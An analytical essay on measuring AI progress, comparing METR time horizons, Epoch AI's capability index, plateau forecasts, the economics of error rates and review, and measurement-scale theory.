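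There is stronger evidence from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Because METR used the ECI, neither a ceiling nor a switch to nines explains the increase. But outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

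### The choice of tasks

All these trends depend on which tasks researchers include. Three of Epoch AI's four measures consist mainly of programming and maths, which suit reinforcement learning. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

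In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At 80 percent success, the horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 18 months at METR's current speed but improve just as fast. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If this continues, real work is improving more slowly than benchmark performance on any scale. Four months is a short time to establish that, and the longer horizons in the comparison were extrapolated rather than measured.

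The human completion times behind METR's chart could also distort the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Stronger people would have finished faster, which would make the longest tasks look too short and the growth in horizons look slower than it was.

### A forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's results supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon grows by less each month, fell on 6 June 2025.

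The scale matters here too, because METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizon itself. On that scale, missing a two-hour horizon by 10 percent counts as an error of 12 minutes, while missing a one-minute horizon by half counts as only 30 seconds. The few most recent models therefore largely determined the fit. The S-shaped curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues had fitted only the S-shaped curve to reduce that error. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they had no later results to test it on.

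Results soon contradicted the preprint's curve. The curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point in June 2025, so the horizon could at most double after that. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve passing near that point would level off below about 4.6 hours. On 5 February 2026, the date on the preprint, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, and even the low end of the uncertainty range, 5.3 hours, is above that limit.

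Their second model multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning. The reasoning curve had its inflection point in June 2026, and the model matched METR's projection until July, then levelled off. METR's old seven-month doubling trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, would have reached only about five hours by then, so models had passed both projections months earlier. People who expected exponential growth were also too cautious. Cotra, who works at METR, decided in February 2026 that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January were "much too conservative".

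The ECI record kept rising after July. It went from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, about twice the gain that Epoch AI's trend line predicted for those five months.

The idea behind the second model remains reasonable. Ge and colleagues suggest that AI advances in waves, with each new technique improving quickly and then levelling off. They prove that if evenly spaced waves multiply one another, their combined growth continues until the last wave, but at a shrinking percentage rate. For most of that time the horizon would grow by more hours each year, but each doubling would take longer than the one before. Progress would then speed up when measured in horizon length and slow down when measured in nines. Lengthening doubling times would be the sign of this pattern, but METR's had shortened from seven months to under four.

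Epoch AI's tests support part of this account, since the speed-up came with one technique, reasoning. Gains from reasoning could still level off, but the early part of an S-shaped curve gives little indication of when. METR declines to fit such curves because, before growth visibly slows, tiny differences in the results produce very different estimates of the final level.

### Does intelligence get harder to improve?

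In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the growth of a system's intelligence with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Scaling laws look like evidence of high and rising recalcitrance, because each further cut in errors takes many times more compute. Someone might object that this pattern is another artefact of the accuracy scale, and that we would see the opposite if we measured progress by horizon length.

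Late gains don't accelerate when progress is counted in errors. If the error rate falls as compute to the power −α, horizon length grows roughly as compute to the power α. With α = 0.154, the exponent from the Chinchilla experiments, ten times the compute makes the horizon 1.43 times as long. The table starts with a horizon of 100 steps and assumes that compute grows tenfold a year.

| Year | Compute | Horizon | Steps gained in the year | Steps gained per extra unit of compute |
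|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | 100 steps | – | – |
| 1 | 10 units | 143 steps | 43 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 100 units | 203 steps | 61 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1,000 units | 290 steps | 87 | 0.10 |

The horizon grows faster every year, but each unit of compute contributes about a seventh of what it did the year before. Exponential growth over time is therefore compatible with steeply diminishing returns, as long as the budget also grows exponentially. Constantin's straight line on ImageNet also reflects diminishing returns. Each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor, accuracy gained roughly the same number of nines, so each added computer contributed less.

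The decline is steeper for nines and accuracy. After a tenfold increase in compute, one more unit of compute adds a tenth as many nines as before and a fourteenth as many points of accuracy. Compute would have increasing returns on the horizon scale only if α were above 1. A developer could still see increasing returns in money, but with α at 0.154, only if an agent's value grew faster than about the 6.5th power of its horizon.

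The blog post about Mollick's charts raises the related doubt that longer horizons may just reflect longer and more expensive runs. Longer runs probably explain part of the trend. But Fogelson and colleagues note that extra thinking time has had sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks, so it would be hard to sustain a constant doubling time through longer runs alone.

However, the scaling laws hold the training method fixed, while Bostrom's recalcitrance covers every way of improving a system, including discovering better methods. Actual time horizons have grown much faster than the scaling laws alone would predict. When they doubled every seven months, they grew 3.3-fold a year while training compute grew about fourfold, so horizons grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.86. At a doubling every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold a year, and if compute still grows fourfold, the exponent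 is 1.7, which looks like increasing returns.

These exponents credit training compute with all the gains developers made in other ways. Counting better algorithms as extra compute raises the yearly increase to twelvefold and lowers the two exponents to 0.48 and 0.93, so both show diminishing returns. Recalcitrance therefore depends at least as much on what counts as effort as on how intelligence is measured.

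Faster progress alone does not show whether effort rose or recalcitrance (resistance to improvement) fell, since either would raise Bostrom's ratio. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two by dividing the process into stages. A higher ECI gives a company more AI labour, which adds to its total research effort, and that effort raises the ECI again. Recalcitrance applies at the last stage. Davidson thinks that reinforcement learning made progress somewhat easier for a given amount of research, which would mean lower recalcitrance. But he adds that the more of the recent speed-up came from AI labour, the weaker this conclusion is.

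METR thinks that AI labour probably accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. If so, the company's models are improving twice as fast mainly because more work goes into them, and each further improvement may be as hard to make as before. METR also found no sign of diminishing returns strong enough to cancel out the extra effort and stop the acceleration. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments is plausible later.

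## Which scale fits what people want to know?

The difficulty of gaining another nine doesn't settle how much that nine is worth. Take a company that gives an AI system a million tasks a year, such as sorting invoices, and loses $50 on average for each error:

| Accuracy | Errors a year | Cost of errors | Saved by the latest nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | $5 million | – |
| 99% | 10,000 | $500,000 | $4.5 million |
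| 99.9% | 1,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 | $5,000 | $45,000 |

For this company, percentage points are the right scale, because every point of accuracy prevents 10,000 errors and saves $500,000, whatever the system's starting accuracy. An accuracy curve that flattens near the top would correctly show that the company's savings are flattening too. Even if Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same amount of work, each nine saves the company a tenth as much as the one before.

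### When can people stop checking?

The company could also pay somebody $2 a task to review the system's work. Assume for now that the reviewer catches every error and corrects it at no extra cost. Review then costs $2 million a year at any accuracy, and skipping it becomes cheaper once the error rate drops below 2/50, or 4 percent.

| Accuracy | Yearly cost without review | Yearly cost with review |
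|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5 million | $2 million |
| 95% | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| 96% | $2 million | $2 million |
| 97% | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| 99% | $0.5 million | $2 million |

Below 96 percent accuracy, the company pays for review on every task, so an improvement from, say, 80 to 95 percent saves it nothing. Each point above 96 percent still saves $500,000, so going from 90 to 99 percent now saves $1.5 million rather than $4.5 million.

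Crossing the threshold also changes how the company works. At $30 an hour, $2 pays for four minutes of review, so reviewing a million tasks takes about 35 people working full time for a year. Without review, the company can give the system far more tasks than those people could check. A small gain in accuracy around 96 percent can change the use of AI more than a large gain at lower accuracy.

Review is worth its cost only when the error rate exceeds the cost of reviewing a task divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $2, the reliability needed to skip it is 96 percent when an error costs $50 and 99.96 percent when an error costs $5,000. Each tenfold increase in the cost of an error adds one nine to the reliability that unsupervised work requires, which makes nines a natural scale for deciding what a system may do alone.

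Real reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of them, the review is worth paying for only while the error rate is above 5 percent, so the company should stop reviewing once accuracy reaches 95 percent.

It can also review selectively. Suppose the system is 99 percent accurate, and 80 percent of its errors are in the tenth of tasks on which it is least confident. If a reviewer catches every error in those tasks, reviewing only them costs $200,000 and prevents 8,000 errors that would have cost $400,000. Total costs fall from $500,000 to $300,000, the same reduction as raising accuracy to 99.4 percent without review. This is one reason to measure how well agents predict their own failures, as the Princeton researchers did.

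### Longer tasks and higher stakes

Late nines can be worth more than early ones when a single mistake ruins a long job. Imagine a company with 10,000 jobs a year, each a chain of 100 steps, which earns $500 for every job that its agent completes without a mistake. If errors are independent, its earnings are:

| Step accuracy | Jobs completed | Earnings | Added by the latest nine |
|---|---|---|---|
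| 90% | fewer than 1 | almost nothing | – |
| 99% | 3,660 | $1.83 million | $1.83 million |
| 99.9% | 9,048 | $4.52 million | $2.69 million |
| 99.99% | 9,900 | $4.95 million | $0.43 million |

The third nine is worth the most here, while for jobs of 1,000 steps the fourth would be worth the most. Each further nine is worth less than the one before, unless the company moves on to longer jobs.

High stakes have a similar effect. US and European guidance on airliner design links the acceptable failure rate to how bad the failure would be. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels of reliability for industrial safety equipment, such as a valve that must close when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A plant's designers choose a level according to how much they need to reduce the risk.

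| Requirement | Highest acceptable failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial safety, level 1 | 1 in 10 times the equipment has to act | 1 |
| Industrial safety, level 4 | 1 in 10,000 times the equipment has to act | 4 |
| Airliner, "major" failure | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 5 |
| Airliner, "hazardous" failure | 1 in 10 million flight hours | 7 |
| Airliner, "catastrophic" failure | 1 in a billion flight hours | 9 |

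The industrial levels are one nine apart, and the airliner categories are two nines apart. The two sets of figures use different units, so nine nines per flight hour and four nines per use are not directly comparable. A system that improves from three nines to four may become ten times safer and still be unsuitable for a job that requires seven.

Nobody could show nine nines by testing alone, because the 3/n rule would require about three billion flight hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the overall failure rate from those of the parts, including the backups for critical ones. That is much harder for a neural network, which has no list of parts with known failure rates.

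The stakes can also rise as a system improves. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that misbehaves in a share ε of cases, where the harm per case grows by a factor of r every year. Expected harm after t years is proportional to ε × rᵗ. If the rate of misbehaviour halves each year but the harm per case triples, expected harm still grows by half each year.

### When one success is enough

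In research, failures may cost little, and a single success can be valuable. If a computer can check a proposed proof, for example, a mathematician can discard the failed attempts unread. At $20 an attempt, a success costs on average:

| Success rate | Average attempts per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $2,000 |
| 90% | 1.11 | $22.22 |
| 99% | 1.01 | $20.20 |

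Raising the success rate from 0.01 to 1 percent adds only 0.004 nines but saves $198,000 per success, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent adds a whole nine and saves $2. Log-odds show the early gain much better.

At a 1 percent success rate, 100 independent attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 300 give a 95 percent chance.

The case for tolerating failures also depends on how easy it is to recognise a success. If it costs $500 to have an expert check each answer, the cost per success at a 1 percent success rate rises from $2,000 to $52,000. The check must also be very reliable. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong, because there are 99 bad answers for every good one.

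### Two engineers, one agent

Two people with the same agent can rightly disagree about how much an improvement matters. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One has to check the agent's code every few hours of work and wants fewer mistakes in it. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can complete with a tolerable risk of failure.

Suppose the first engineer checks the code after every piece of work that would take a person two hours, and the second accepts a 20 percent risk of failure. With a constant hazard rate, they get:

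| Agent's 50% time horizon | First engineer: success on two-hour pieces | Second engineer: longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 93.3% | 6.4 hours |
| 40 hours | 96.6% | 12.9 hours |
| 80 hours | 98.3% | 25.8 hours |

The first engineer gains 3.3 percentage points and then 1.7, while the second gains 6.4 hours and then 12.9. Eventually the first engineer will notice almost no difference between a cheap model and the most expensive one, but the second will still have a reason to pay more. The first engineer could end up in the second's position by checking less often, as the invoice company did when it stopped reviewing.

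Sometimes only rank matters, as with a government contract that Fogelson and colleagues mention, which goes to the best-performing model, so a lead of a hundredth of a point could win the whole contract. They also argue that, for some dangerous abilities, most of the harm may come once models pass a fixed level, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability. Later gains may then matter less than how many people have access to a model above that level.

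These differences affect policy. If a country restricts a rival's access to advanced chips, the rival's models will eventually catch up on abilities whose value has a ceiling, as long as the rival's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. The gap could last on abilities whose value has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues therefore treat the choice of measure as a claim about which abilities matter.

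### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Dollars, completed jobs and hours are familiar units. Many charts of AI progress are meant to show something more general, how capable models are, and it is unclear whether capability has a unit.

Psychologists faced the same problem long before. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as how loud a sound seems. After seven years of debate, its 19 members still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed to settle the matter by distinguishing several kinds of scale. Besides plain labels, such as the numbers on football shirts, he described three:

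- An ordinal scale gives only an order. A mineral that scratches another is harder, but the step from hardness 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4.
- An interval scale also has equal steps. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary.
- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so a plank of two metres is twice as long as a plank of one metre.

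Stevens distinguished these scales by which changes to the numbers lose no information. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order. An interval scale allows changes only to the zero and the size of the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a ratio scale allows changes only to the size of the unit.

Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 28 points on a test. The gains are 10 and 8, so progress seems to slow down. If we square the scores, we get 100, 400 and 784, with gains of 300 and 384, so progress seems to speed up. If the scores only rank the models by capability, both versions are equally good, and neither can show whether capability is growing faster or slower.

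Accuracy is a ratio scale for how many tasks a model gets right, and it is doubtful only as a measure of the model's underlying ability.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI is one of the most careful attempts to put general capability on a scale with equal steps. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the log-odds formula from earlier becomes an expected score on each benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

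C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, have the same difficulty, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

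Nobody can observe capability or difficulty directly, so a computer program searches for the values of C, D and a that together best explain all the models' scores on all the benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still get comparable values if enough other models link those benchmarks. The early version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

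The zero and the unit are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between models therefore depend on the choice of scale and don't measure differences in capability. GPT-5's score is 15 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on Epoch AI's scale, but 46 percent higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, where GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81.

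Differences between ECI values are supposed to mean more. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But these equal steps come from the S-shaped curve in the formula. The table compares three ways to convert the same rises in score into gains in capability, for a benchmark with a slope of 1:

| Rise in score | S-shaped curve | Straight line | Nines |
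|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 unit | 23 points | 0.27 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 unit | 15 points | 0.35 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 unit | 7 points | 0.40 |

Progress is steady in the first column of gains, slows in the second and speeds up in the third. The benchmark scores do not clearly support Epoch AI's choice, either. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, the line predicted held-out scores about as well. The two versions explained 86.4 and 86.8 percent of the variation.

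### Lewis's objection

Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of known size. In his view, the size of a gain is meaningful only if the score is proportional to what the test measures, and what the test measures is proportional to what people care about. Somebody who answers six maths questions out of ten is probably better at maths than somebody who answers four, but not 50 percent better.

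METR's time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but it has the same problem. METR estimated 50 percent horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd. The unit also depends on which people METR times, since a task that takes one programmer two hours can take another four.

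Lewis thinks the exact choice of curve matters little to the overall picture the ECI gives. Ranking the models gives a similar chart. The bigger problem is that the method assumes the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, from chess puzzles to science questions, and lets only the difficulty and slope differ. If the curves for harder benchmarks have different shapes, steady progress could look like a speed-up or a slowdown.

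Designers also choose benchmarks to suit the models of the day. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and that many of them test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at such tests, so the change in benchmarks might explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. METR's results could have a similar flaw, because its shortest tasks come from a different collection than most of its longer ones. If this explanation is right, a single benchmark should show no speed-up, and WeirdML shows none.

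This alternative is plausible, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Sharper benchmarks alone don't necessarily distort the index, because the method estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. He did not refit the index without the newer benchmarks because the little data left might be too noisy to show a real speed-up.

His standard may also be too strict. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that researchers often know more than the order of the points on a scale, even when they don't know that the steps between them are all equal. They might know, for example, that no step is three or more times as large as any other.

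Such partial knowledge could help interpret the ECI, whose recent trend is 2.3 times as steep as its earlier one. If a point near the top of the scale always represents at least half as much progress as a point lower down, capability must have grown faster recently. If it could represent only a third as much, the steeper slope doesn't establish that. Nobody has established either limit, so the case for a real acceleration also needs evidence from outside the index.

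Statisticians have criticised Stevens's categories too. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use them ignore both old criticisms and later advances in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data, which his rules forbid, often gives useful results, but a useful average does not show that the steps on the scale are equal.

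### Counting failures instead

The best reply to Lewis is to measure outcomes instead of capability. If a company's system used to fail on 100 of every 1,000 jobs and now fails on 10, the company knows, without any theory of intelligence, that it has 90 fewer failures per 1,000 jobs to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that Stevens later called the scales for counts and probabilities "absolute", because even their unit is fixed.

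Nines also have a clear meaning on this view. An error rate has a true zero, so Stevens's rules allow taking its logarithm. Each additional nine always means a tenth as many failures, though not necessarily an equal gain in capability or money.

Lewis largely agrees with this approach. He recommends replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones, and considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI's overall effect. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. The ECI can also help answer specific questions, because Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts each index value back into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

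Counting failures can also mislead, because people give better systems harder work. Suppose an old model fails on 2 percent of routine jobs and 15 percent of difficult ones, and a company uses it only for 1,000 routine jobs. It fails 20 times. A new model fails on 1 percent of routine jobs and 5 percent of difficult ones, so the company gives it 600 routine and 400 difficult jobs, and it fails 26 times. The new model is better at both kinds of work, yet failures per thousand jobs have risen by 30 percent. To see the improvement, the company has to count failures separately for each kind of job.
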